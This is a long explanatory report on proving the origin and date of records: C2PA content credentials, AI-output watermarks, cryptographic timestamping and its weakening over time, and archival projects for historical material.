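C2PA keeps one list of issuers of signing certificates and another of timestamping authorities, according to *Trust lists* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the C2PA standard. The issuers on the signing list give certificates to approved cameras and programs. The list does not name photographers or newspapers.

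To get such a certificate, a manufacturer must put its product through C2PA's conformance programme, which started in June 2025. The manufacturer signs a legal agreement and provides evidence that the product follows the specification and meets security requirements, and C2PA adds the product to a public list. An issuer can then supply the certificate, though C2PA explains that the issuer may first ask for fresh evidence from the device, such as a hardware check for tampering. The certificate records which of two security levels the product has reached. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach the higher one, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

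Before the programme existed, validators relied on an interim list that C2PA describes as unofficial. C2PA closed the list to new certificates on January 1, 2026, but those already on it remain valid until they expire. Quinn (2025), in slides for the news-standards body IPTC, explained that pictures signed with an interim certificate before it expired will always count as valid "against the legacy trust model". Software makers are supposed to show users which of the two lists a signer is on.

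Two validators can therefore give different results for the same file even when both work correctly. If the newspaper signed a picture in 2024 with an interim certificate, a tool that uses only the official list will not recognise the signer, while a tool that also uses the interim list will. According to the Initiative's page, C2PA's public Verify tool still relies on the interim list. Version 2.3 lets software record which trust list it used to check the earlier versions of a file. Whenever the committee checks a picture, it should note the trust list, the date and the tool.

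Validators can also accept lists from other organisations, and a user can keep a private address book of certificates. The committee could add the certificate of a library it has dealt with for years, without waiting for C2PA to approve the library's software. An outsider would then have to decide whether to trust the committee's choice.

### What a valid credential shows

If the protest picture has a trusted credential, the committee knows which certificate holder's key signed it, what the signer asserted, and that the file has not changed since. C2PA states in its 2025 paper that credentials do not establish whether the provenance data is true, so the committee has to check by other means whether the picture represents the protest fairly.

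A camera that signs its photos will sign a photo of anything, including a screen displaying an AI-generated crowd. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* is meant to prevent this by testing whether the camera captured a three-dimensional subject. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images. A depth test also cannot detect a staged protest, because hired extras are physically in front of the camera.

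A credential could expose some false captions, even though it does not cover the caption on the newspaper's page. If a photograph captioned as a 2026 protest was taken in 2014, a signed capture date would show this, provided the camera recorded the date and someone checks it. The date usually comes from the camera's clock, which the owner may be able to change. A trusted timestamp is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the signature existed by a certain time.

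A credential also doesn't show what the photographer left out. If the newspaper supplies three signed pictures of the emptiest part of the road, all three will pass verification. To estimate attendance, the committee would want every frame the photographer took that day.

Apple (2026) introduced a different design, Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro. The main camera's sensor signs the pixels as it captures them, and Apple's cloud service develops the signed data into a reference picture that nobody can alter. Users can compare this picture with the finished photo. This would help with the cropped protest picture, because the reader could see what the editor removed. The reader has to trust Apple instead of the issuers on C2PA's list.

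MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that the feature is opt-in. The user must select the mode before taking the picture, so someone who unexpectedly films an accident at the reactor will probably not have it on. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that a user could still photograph a screen, and that its promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

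### Devices that signed false images

A flaw discovered in September 2025 let Nikon's Z6III camera sign images it had not taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued, but some verification tools continued to accept those certificates.

The specification makes this kind of failure possible. A validator may have to query the issuer online to learn that a certificate has been revoked, and C2PA makes that query optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. A validator that skips the query records that it did so but doesn't have to reject the picture. A manifest can also contain a saved reply from around the time of signing, when the certificate was still valid, and the rules allow a validator to rely on that reply without querying the issuer again.

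Revocation may also come too late. If a trusted timestamp shows that a signature existed before the revocation took effect, the signature remains valid. This rule works well if a thief steals a camera's key in June and the issuer revokes the certificate the same day, because the owner's pictures from May stay valid. But a design flaw may exist for weeks before anyone reports it, and the same rule then protects any forgeries people made in those weeks. The issuer could backdate the revocation, but validators that checked the earlier date would then also reject genuine pictures from that period.

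Apple has taken the stricter approach. According to 9to5Mac, it may revoke earlier authentications from any sensor it decides may have been compromised. That could invalidate forgeries that a timestamp would otherwise protect, but an honest photographer could also lose the proof for an important picture. The committee should therefore record the result of each check at the time.

More recently, Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated picture that C2PA's tools accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the programme's top security rating. Buchanan argued that nobody can realistically fix the underlying weakness in Android phones already sold. YouTube also wrongly labelled a video that Buchanan posted there as "captured with a camera".

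Nobody had to break the hash function or the signature method in either case. The devices signed images that had not come from their sensors, and the signatures protected this false claim about their origin as well as they would have protected a true one. A credential still makes forgery harder for most people, so it is useful evidence for an ordinary news picture. For a picture that might decide a trial or an election, the committee should also want photographs by someone else at the scene, the original file and the photographer's account.

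### What happens on social media

Many people would see the protest picture on social media, where platforms often remove credentials or fail to display them. Some of this is a side effect of ordinary processing. Platforms compress uploads to save space, and they have long stripped metadata so that users do not publish their home address along with a photo.

In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. The same month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that platforms had labelled 169 of 516 AI-generated test posts, about a third. It repeated the audit in March 2026, and the results were still uneven.

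These tests looked at AI-generated material, but a platform that discards the manifest of an AI video will probably also discard the manifest of a photographer's picture. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* advises customers to check each platform's documentation for how it handles the data. TikTok's move to C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 suggests that the largest platforms are taking more interest, though membership does not oblige a company to show its users anything.

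When labelling is this patchy, a missing label is only weak evidence that a picture is not AI-generated. Suppose 30 of every 100 pictures on a platform are AI-generated and the platform labels 10 of those. The other 90 pictures include 20 AI-generated ones, so an unlabelled picture still has a 22% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 30% for pictures overall. The committee would learn more by asking the newspaper for the file than by inspecting a copy on a platform.

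### Privacy

The details that make a record easier to check can also endanger the person who made it. A signed video of police violence may reveal where and when it was filmed, and on which device. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, has warned for years that provenance systems could expose such people. It has also warned that viewers may disbelieve those who lack the right equipment or choose not to use it. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* treats the metadata as a new source of data for others to store and use, and examines its connections to identity systems and outside repositories.

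C2PA says credentials are opt-in, and its specification strongly encourages developers to let people control whether a file includes particular provenance data. A camera's certificate identifies an approved product and need not name the camera's owner. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, develops the optional statements that link a file to a named person.

Its second answer is redaction, which lets a program that uses a signed file to make a new version delete assertions from the earlier manifest, such as the location. The program has to record the deletion and the type of information deleted, so a reader can tell that a location is missing without learning what it was. Nobody may redact the list of actions or the hard binding, because without them a reader could not follow the file's history or check its integrity.

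Redaction works only on copies that nobody has released yet. Even then, if the newspaper blurs a protester's face but leaves the camera's thumbnail in the earlier manifest, anyone who opens the manifest may still see the face. Editing software could remove the thumbnail automatically, but the photographer has to trust that it does.

The opt-in answer is weaker because it protects people only while they can refuse without a penalty. If news agencies stop buying unsigned pictures, or a government requires named credentials for anything presented as journalism, a photographer is no longer free to omit credentials. C2PA can design a format that works without names, but it cannot stop an employer or a state from demanding them. The committee could reduce the pressure by accepting unsigned material and judging it on other evidence.

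### Marking AI output and proving camera originals

Content Credentials can mark a file as AI output or support a claim that it came from a camera. Signers use the same format for both purposes, but their motives differ.

A generator marks AI output by writing a label into the record of actions. One label means that a trained model created the whole file, and others mean that a picture mixes AI material with something else. C2PA's white paper also describes an assertion that names the model, and a way to record the prompt and settings. This could help archivists preserve AI output, since a saved picture would come with much of the context they otherwise have to write down by hand. But prompts may contain private information, so developers have a reason to leave them out.

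Developers add such marks only if they choose to or are required to. Someone who wants to deceive the public about the protest can use a model that adds no mark, or remove the mark before posting. But a photographer with a genuine picture will want its credential to survive. If someone strips the credential from a copy and calls the picture fake, the newspaper can still produce the signed original.

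That difference helps explain why broadcasters now stress proof of their own footage. *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026) reports from a provenance conference in Tokyo that people once hoped C2PA would expose fakes, but that its role is shifting to proving real footage is real, now that AI can produce video nobody can tell from the real thing. The article's main example is Ukraine's public broadcaster, which has faced AI disinformation during the war. The British government also announced a trial of credentials on some of its own content in October 2026, which Government Communications' *Content Credentials* presents as a way to help the public recognise official material.

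Proof of origin works best for organisations that control the whole path from camera to viewer, and even they have gaps. Japanese broadcasters cannot yet carry credentials in the broadcast signal, according to 小寺. Much of the footage in a war or an accident comes from bystanders, who may send it through a messaging app that strips the manifest. A broadcaster can sign such a video when it arrives to show that it received this file and vouches for it, but not to prove that the bystander's phone recorded it. The same limitation applies to pictures from before the standard existed.

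### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect them as artificial. The marking must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Under a deal that EU negotiators reached in May 2026, developers whose systems were already on the market before August had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Tools are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input.

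Organisations that use AI have their own duty to disclose deepfakes, and to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore publish a politician's AI-drafted column on nuclear power without telling readers, as long as an editor had checked it. So the committee cannot rely on the law alone to keep undisclosed AI text out of its set of opinion articles.

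Drafts of the voluntary code of practice that accompanies Article 50 called for developers to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone. Signed metadata gives precise information but is easy to remove. Adding a watermark helps because it survives more processing, though it carries far less information.

California's AI Transparency Act has also applied since August 2, 2026. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, made by generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Developers of these systems have to embed a hidden disclosure in the content, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool that checks whether their system made a given file.

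From January 1, 2027, California will also require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find in a file, and will forbid them from knowingly stripping data that meets an established standard. That rule addresses the failures that the *Washington Post* and Indicator found, and anyone can repeat their tests after it takes effect to see whether it works. From 2028, manufacturers of new cameras and phones sold in the state will have to let users record provenance data.

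### Watermarks in text

Text is the hardest material to mark and the most important to a committee that studies opinion. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification describes how to embed a manifest in plain text as a sequence of invisible characters. The manifest includes a hash of the text, so changing a word causes a mismatch. But the manifest is lost if someone retypes the passage or a program removes unusual characters.

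A statistical watermark marks text through the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple version in 2023. Before a model picks each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half, and the model becomes slightly more likely to pick a favoured word. The division changes from word to word, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can check for the mark by counting the favoured words.

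In an invented example, ordinary writing uses favoured words 50% of the time and watermarked writing 60%. A human article of 1,000 words would contain about 500 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. A watermarked article would contain about 600, which is more than six standard deviations higher, and a human article would almost never reach that count by chance. In a survey answer of 50 words, the expected counts are 25 and 30, and about one human answer in ten would reach 30 by chance. The method therefore suits long articles much better than the short answers in the committee's survey.

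Editing also weakens the signal. If someone rewrites half of the 1,000-word article, the expected count falls to about 550, which is still unusual but much less conclusive. In *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, OpenAI reported in 2024 that its text watermark withstood local changes such as paraphrasing but was less robust against translation or rewriting by another model. OpenAI also worried that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini assistant since 2024 with SynthID, which chooses words in a more elaborate way.

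Testing for these watermarks, unlike checking a digital signature, normally requires a secret held by the developer. Publishing that secret would help people remove the watermark or add it to human writing, so the committee would have to send its articles to each developer's checking tool and trust the answers. A negative answer would show only that the tool had not found that company's watermark, since another model could have written the text.

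No existing mark can prove that a person composed a text. A camera can sign data from its sensor, but a word processor receives only keystrokes, and the person typing may be copying from a chatbot on another screen. C2PA has a label for edits made by a human, but this is only an assertion in a signed file. For new evidence of human judgment, the committee would do better to interview people in person and sign the audio recordings the same day. A single manifest can cover a collection of files, so the committee could sign the recordings and their transcripts together. A later reader could then check a doubtful transcript against the recording.

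## Proving that a file existed by a certain date

A computer records dates for every file, but the file's owner can change them by resetting the clock or typing a short command. The dates can also mislead without any dishonesty. Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI*, which describes a project to protect old news photographs, includes a sample record that lists a digital image as last modified on December 22, 1989. A photographer took the picture on slide film that day, but the digital file comes from a scan made decades later.

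If the committee receives interview transcripts dated 2019 from a university, those dates do not show that the transcripts are older than ChatGPT. A trusted timestamp would help because it is evidence, from someone other than the file's owner, that the file existed by a stated time.

### Getting the date from someone else

Haber and Stornetta (1991), researchers at the American telecommunications laboratory Bellcore, described how to produce evidence that a file existed by a certain date in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. An examiner can test the ink and paper of an old letter, but a digital file has neither, so they set out to date the data instead of the medium. They wanted to stop users from giving a document a false date, even with the timestamping service's help, and to keep the document's contents hidden from the service.

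RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes the simplest kind of service. It works like this:

1. The university's computer hashes a transcript and sends the hash to a timestamping authority. The transcript stays at the university.
2. The authority adds the time from its own clock and a serial number, and signs the hash and the time together.
3. The university stores the signed reply, called a token, with the transcript.
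4. Years later, a checker hashes the transcript again, compares the result with the hash in the token, and verifies the authority's signature.

Sending only the hash keeps most files private, but very short records are an exception. If a survey answer is just "yes" or "no", anyone who sees the hash can hash both words and see which matches. The university can prevent this by adding a long random number to each short record before hashing it, and keeping the number with the record.

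A timestamp token shows that someone had the file by a certain time, but not who wrote it or whether its contents are true. It also doesn't show what else the owner timestamped. In 2026, a fraudster could forge two memos from a minister, one calling a reactor safe and the other calling it dangerous, and timestamp both. In 2030, the fraudster could publish whichever memo fit the news and destroy the other.

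A timestamp sets only the latest possible date for a file. A record can also establish its earliest possible date if it contains something that nobody could have known sooner. For example, an interviewer could start a recording by reading out the winning numbers from the previous night's lottery, then timestamp the recording that evening. Unless someone added the opening to an older recording, the interview took place that day. Someone could still use software to fake the whole recording in an afternoon, but they would have only the hours between the lottery draw and the timestamp to do it.

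### Stopping the timestamper from cheating

The simple service depends on the authority's honesty. In 2030, an employee with access to the signing key could set the clock back and issue a token dated 2019 that would pass every check.

Haber and Stornetta proposed linking the certificates. Suppose each new certificate contains a hash of the one before it. To insert a false certificate between numbers 501 and 502 later, the service would have to change number 502, which would change its hash, so it would also have to change number 503 and every later one. Customers who already hold the real certificates could expose the fraud. The service could still rewrite the chain by colluding with all those customers, so it also needs to put a hash somewhere that neither it nor its customers control.

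Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) says that a company called Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and calls its chain of hashes the longest-running. The journalism institute Poynter (2026) notes that hashes have appeared in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times* since at least 1995. Once the newspaper reaches libraries and subscribers, the service cannot change the published hash. A service that publishes a hash every Sunday could still misdate a file by a few days, but not by years.

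One short hash can cover any number of files if the service arranges their hashes in a Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. For eight transcripts with hashes H1 to H8, the service joins H1 and H2 and hashes the result to get H12, then does the same with the other pairs to get H34, H56 and H78. It joins and hashes these in pairs to get H1234 and H5678, then joins and hashes those two to get the root, a single hash that it prints in the newspaper.

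Suppose the university later has to prove that transcript 3 was among the eight. It supplies the transcript and three other hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The checker does the rest:

| The checker starts with | The proof supplies | The checker computes |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript 3 | – | H3 |
| H3 | H4 | H34 |
| H34 | H12 | H1234 |
| H1234 | H5678 | The root |

If the result matches the root in the newspaper, transcript 3 existed when the newspaper went to press. Changing one comma in the transcript would change H3 and every hash computed from it, so the final result would not match. The checker never sees the other seven transcripts. The service cannot add a ninth transcript later, because a good hash function makes it impractical to find a different set of files that produces the same root.

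Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of files it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. A library with ten million newspaper pages needs 24 levels, because 2²³ is about 8.4 million and 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million. The proof for any one page is therefore 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes. The committee's 1,000 transcripts need only ten hashes each, or 320 bytes.

Many services now put the root in a public ledger instead of a newspaper. Bitcoin's founding paper cites Haber and Stornetta, and Bitcoin's ledger works similarly, with each block of transactions containing a hash of the previous block. To change an old block, a forger would have to repeat the enormous computation behind it and every later block while the rest of the network kept adding new ones. OpenTimestamps, a free protocol, collects many users' hashes into a tree and places the root in a Bitcoin transaction.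 Bitcoin's rules allow some error in each block's time, so the date is accurate to within a few hours, which is precise enough for a historical record.

Someone must still have the ledger when the checker needs it. Thousands of computers hold Bitcoin's ledger today, but nobody can promise that they will in 2080. Libraries have kept newspapers for centuries. Since the root is only 64 characters long, the university could publish it in both Bitcoin's ledger and a newspaper, and send it to a few other libraries.

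### Why proofs get weaker with age

A signed token is useful only while nobody else can produce the same signature. Many older tokens and signatures use RSA, a method whose public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can rebuild the secret key and sign as its owner, so the number must be too large to factor.

Netscape's browser from March 1999 accepted certificates from a Canadian issuer whose key was only 512 bits long. In *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) found the issuer's old certificate in a web archive and factored the key on a desktop computer. Someone with the factored key could now sign a certificate, date it 1999, and have it pass any check that relied on the signature alone.

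People have since factored much larger numbers. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published the two prime factors of an 896-bit number that cryptographers had set as a public challenge. Weis, who works at Anthropic, found them on September 19, 2026 with help from the company's AI model Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, explained that this was the second time in 16 days that someone broke the record. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Claude adapted existing software to run on GPUs, the chips also used to train AI models, and the factoring took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing.

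Archives need to know how much harder it is to break a 1024-bit key, a common size in the 1990s and 2000s. The standard formula for the best general factoring method suggests that factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, which would be about 900 GPU-years, or roughly a month on 10,000 GPUs. This estimate is rough because the last stage of the computation is hard to divide among machines. It fits Weis's view, reported by Ivezic, that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1024-bit keys. By the same formula, a 2048-bit key would take tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit number.

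Forging a signature may not require factoring. In *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier described researchers who forged 1024-bit RSA signatures using 1,380 core-years of computing over about five months. Their attack works only on signatures without the formatting that software normally adds, so it does not threaten most real signatures. In November, Kovacs reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) that AI agents working with cryptographers had reduced the resources needed for both the forgery and the factoring.

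Suppose a ministry signed a letter about reactor safety in 2005 with a 1024-bit key. The signature no longer shows that the letter is genuine, because a well-funded forger could now recover the key and sign a different letter dated 2005. If the ministry had published the letter's hash in a newspaper at the time, a reader could still tell the two letters apart, because a published hash has no secret key for a forger to recover. Haber and Stornetta explain in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that their scheme depends on the hash function and on certain hash values remaining available.

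### Renewing a proof before it fails

An archive can protect an old token by timestamping it again before anyone can forge it. Suppose the university obtained a token in 2019 with a signature method that experts expect to fail by 2035. In 2027 it sends a hash of that token to an authority that uses a stronger method, and stores the new token with the old one. A checker in 2040 verifies the 2027 token, which shows that the 2019 token already existed in 2027. Nobody could forge signatures made with the older method in 2027, so the 2019 token must be genuine and the transcript must have existed in 2019.

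RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, sets out a format for such chains of evidence. It covers two kinds of renewal, one of which takes much less work than the other. If only the signature method is getting weak, the archive can renew the token without reprocessing the files. With a hash tree, a single new token can protect all ten million newspaper pages.

If the hash function itself is getting weak, the archive has to hash every file again with a stronger function, combine the new hashes with the old evidence, and have the whole set timestamped. Timestamping the old hashes again is not enough, because someone who had prepared two files with the same old hash could still swap one for the other. A library that keeps its newspaper scans on tape in another city might need months to read them all, so it has to start well before the function fails.

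A missed renewal can be impossible to repair. If the university waits until 2036 and someone can forge signatures made with the old method by then, a new timestamp proves only that the 2019 token existed in 2036. The token could have been forged before the new timestamp was added, so the archive would have to rely on other evidence, such as copies held elsewhere.

Archives also need to learn of weaknesses in time, and an announcement in December 2026 suggests that they may not. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are keeping their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries secret. That may be sensible for security, but someone checking a file's date in 2040 will need to know when each signature method stopped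 being safe. If someone could already forge a method's signatures in the autumn of 2026, a token signed with that method in November would be doubtful.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said on December 2 that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, pointed out that the agencies did not name the affected methods. Experts have tried to identify them from the NSA's accompanying advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Many newer signature methods use these curves, including the widely used Ed25519. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew less confident conclusions from the same advice, because earlier NSA guidance had already recommended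 the same alternatives. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

An archive does not need to wait for the answer, because it has to replace both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures anyway. A large quantum computer could break either kind, and the US government already planned to move to quantum-resistant signatures. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that an executive order from June sets a 2031 deadline for switching signatures on the government's most important systems. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet.

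The main replacement is ML-DSA, a signature standard based on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic found a new quantum attack on the type of lattice that ML-DSA uses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the new attack needs vastly more computation against ML-DSA itself than older attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that it does not break lattice-based cryptography. But CIRG thinks researchers will probably improve the attack soon, and advises people to combine methods based on different mathematics and make each one easy to replace. Schneier raised a similar worry in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum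 Cryptography* (2026), noting that all the quantum-resistant methods are relatively new.

Archives can also use SLH-DSA, another American standard. It relies only on hash functions, which people have studied for longer and which quantum computers are not known to weaken very much. Its signatures are about 8,000 to 50,000 bytes long, compared with 64 for Ed25519. That size is a burden for a website that signs thousands of messages a second, but it hardly matters to a library that signs one root for ten million pages. The university could sign its root with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and also publish it in a newspaper.

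### History without certificates

Most of the records that a historian would want date from before anyone could sign or timestamp them. Content Credentials do nothing for a photograph from 1944. Shapiro and Mattmann (2024), in *AI is Coming for the Past, too*, argue that protecting new material could make old material easier to attack. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Generative AI can fake documents from the past as well as from the present, and makes near-perfect fakes far cheaper than they used to be.
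2. People who make new content can mark it so that others can trace its origin.
3. Once such marks are common, people will learn to distrust content without them.
4. Older content has no such marks.
5. People will therefore be able to cast doubt on genuine old records much more easily.

Easy forgery is a danger even if marks never become common. Shapiro and Mattmann note that forged documents did great harm long before AI. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which claimed to record a Jewish conspiracy, appeared in 1903. A 1921 exposé showed that its author had copied from other works, but the Nazis were still using it decades later. In 1924, four days before a British election, the *Daily Mail* published a letter supposedly from the head of the Communist International. An official investigation in the 1990s concluded that Russian émigrés had probably forged it. Investigators discredited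 both documents without cryptography, but far too late to prevent the damage.

The argument's prediction that people will distrust everything without a mark is less secure. A missing credential is evidence against a picture only if a genuine picture would probably have one. Nobody could digitally sign a photograph in 1944, so genuine and forged pictures with that date would both lack a credential, and its absence should not change anyone's opinion. People may still distrust old pictures for lacking one, and some supporters of credentials want to encourage distrust of unmarked pictures. Poynter's article argues that once provenance data is normal, "its absence will warn audiences to be skeptical". That claim is about new pictures, but a reader scrolling through a feed may not stop to ask how old a picture is.

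Credentials are also still rare on new pictures, so few people can have formed such a habit yet. Shapiro and Mattmann supported their early 2024 forecast with examples of forgery, not with evidence about how audiences treat historical material that lacks credentials.

### A register of the past

Shapiro and Mattmann propose that AI companies record marked and timestamped versions of old newspapers and other primary documents now, so that anyone could detect later forgeries. The companies could do this because they have already collected much of the world's digital text and media to train their models. They would not have to publish the documents, because a checker could compare hashes, and this would avoid many of the copyright disputes that held back Google's scanning of library books. The companies would benefit too, since they need to separate human records from generated ones when they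 train new models. Shapiro and Mattmann also want them to preserve the training data and the software that used it.

They expect such a register to make forgeries "instantly detectable", which is too optimistic. If someone changed a name in a 1951 newspaper story and the register held the original page, the committee could detect the change by comparing the two. But an exact hash matches only an exact copy. If a library scans its own copy of that page, the new scan will have a different hash even though the page is genuine. Software that compares visible content could find the related page, but someone would still have to judge the differences.

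Newly discovered documents are a harder problem. The 1924 letter was presented as a secret message, so no register would have contained its hash, whether the letter was real or forged. The newspaper's readers could not have learned anything about its authenticity from the missing hash.

A register of hashes also cannot bring back a lost record, so someone has to keep the files as well. Shapiro and Mattmann recall that Slovenia removed more than 18,000 people from its register of residents in 1992 and in many cases destroyed their papers. A published hash could have helped a family prove that a document was genuine, but only if the family still had an exact copy.

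The committee wants to know how AI assistants have affected public judgment, but this plan would have the companies that make those assistants keep the baseline. Publishing the roots would stop a company from quietly changing an entry later, but not from leaving records out at the start. Libraries and archives could build the same register without that conflict of interest, although they have much less money.

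### Two projects for old material

The Global Authentic Memory Initiative (GAMI), a new nonprofit in Munich, wants to build such a system for archives, starting with recorded testimony from Holocaust survivors. For any file, it aims to show the date by which that exact file existed, whether it has changed since, and which institution vouched for it. The institution hashes the file and signs the hash. The system then anchors the signed hash in several public places, while the recording stays in the archive.

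Holocaust testimony is an obvious place to begin because people already deny and distort it, the recordings predate any credential, and the last witnesses who could repeat their accounts are dying. GAMI says it works with the German Federal Archives and several memorial sites, has a working prototype, and is preparing a pilot with three to five institutions. It relies largely on volunteers. GAMI says it knows of no similar effort on a comparable scale, but Poynter's article reports that historians have already secured testimonies from 60,000 genocide survivors.

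Starling Lab, an academic research programme based partly at Stanford University, has finished a small example with Christopher Morris, who photographed the American invasion of Panama in 1989 and has taken nearly 700,000 pictures over 40 years. Morris keeps them in filing cabinets, ready to go into a truck within an hour if a hurricane approaches. Few institutions could take them over. A curator at the Library of Congress told the Lab that photojournalists offer the library at least one archive a week, and that it can acquire one every five years.

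The Lab scanned 131 of the Panama slides and hashed each scan with SHA-256. It separately signed each statement about a picture, such as when Morris took it or which contact sheet it came from, using Ed25519. The Lab then used OpenTimestamps to anchor the statements in Bitcoin, registered the files on other public ledgers, and stored copies of them on several networks that no single company controls.

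It also linked the best-known picture, of a soldier screaming during a firefight, to other evidence about the day, including the contact sheet with the frames before and after, Morris's press credentials and an audio interview with him. A forger who wanted to replace the picture would have to produce convincing versions of all of these, and a reader who doubted the caption could check it against them. The Lab writes that if someone separates the picture from its context, the broken link will immediately reveal this, but that is true only for people who look at the linked version. Anyone can still post a screenshot under a false caption, and people who see it there will see no broken link.

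One statement in the sample record gives the picture's creation date as December 22, 1989, but the timestamp on that statement is from November 3, 2024. Bitcoin's ledger therefore supports only the claim that someone had signed the statement by November 2024. The evidence for 1989 comes from the slides, the notes on their plastic frames, the documents and Morris's account. The Lab's website uses a traffic-light display to show whether a file has changed, who signed it and when it was secured. A hurried visitor could easily read the green light for time as proof of the 1989 date.

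The project also shows why it helps to use more than one kind of proof. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, someone may eventually be able to forge the Lab's Ed25519 signatures. But a statement forged in 2030 could not be anchored in a Bitcoin block from 2024, so a careful checker could still identify the originals.

### Is the window closing?

GAMI argues that archives have only a short time to act, because establishing trust in existing material "will no longer be feasible" once synthetic recordings become indistinguishable from real ones. Starling Lab quotes a stronger claim from Manny Ahmed, who runs the company OpenOrigins. He writes that if you cannot prove a recording existed before the "AI inflection point", you can never again prove it is real, and that this reduces the value of any archive to zero.

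Earlier timestamps are better. Suppose an archive timestamps a survivor's 1995 interview in 2026, and in 2035 someone calls it an AI fake. The timestamp rules out any forgery made after 2026, including any made with the much better tools of the 2030s. If the archive had waited until 2030, a sceptic could claim that the interview was faked with software released in those four extra years. Hashing costs almost nothing, so the archive has little reason to wait.

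A timestamp made in 2026 cannot rule out that the file was forged in 2025. GAMI's case for acting now depends on convincing fakes not yet being widely achievable in 2026, but AI can already produce video that viewers cannot tell from real footage. For a short video clip, the best moment to create a timestamp has already passed. A long interview full of details that historians can check is harder to fake, so a timestamp from 2026 may still exclude most plausible forgeries. New timestamps therefore become less useful gradually, and at different rates for different kinds of record.

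Ahmed's claim fails because archives have other evidence. Morris still has the original slides, and a film expert can examine them for signs that someone copied a digital image onto film. If a library holds a magazine that printed one of the pictures in January 1990, no AI system made that picture. A backup tape kept in a vault since 2003 could settle a dispute about a 1995 interview, provided the vault's records show that nobody replaced it. Archivists have long relied on such custody records to judge authenticity. All of this evidence will remain as AI video improves, although a sceptic may demand to see more of it.

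Magnetic tape decays, a hurricane could destroy Morris's filing cabinets, and in 30 years nobody who was in Panama may be alive to say which soldier is in the picture. A timestamp does not prevent these losses. An archive with a limited budget might do better to first record the photographer's account this year, make a good scan and store the slides somewhere safe. It can then timestamp the files in an afternoon.

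Timestamps matter most for records that have never existed outside a computer. If the university typed its 2019 transcripts straight into a file, published none of them and deleted the audio, there is no film or paper to examine. The committee should have those files hashed and anchored at once, then look for older copies, such as an email attachment or a backup. If another library recorded the transcripts' hashes in 2019, its list would be better evidence of their date than any timestamp the committee could obtain now.

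## Keeping records in custody: the archival tradition

Historians and archivists judged whether records were authentic for centuries before anyone could hash or digitally sign a file. They examined the document, compared it with the papers kept with it, and asked who had held it since it was created. The committee studying nuclear power needs the same methods, because few of its older records have a digital signature or timestamp to check.

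### Comparing a document with others of its kind

A medieval charter could prove that an abbey owned its land, so monks had good reason to forge one. In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel Papebroch argued that many of the oldest French royal charters were fakes, including some belonging to the Benedictine abbey of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine monk, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*. The book founded diplomatics, the study of how people in a given place and period produced official documents.

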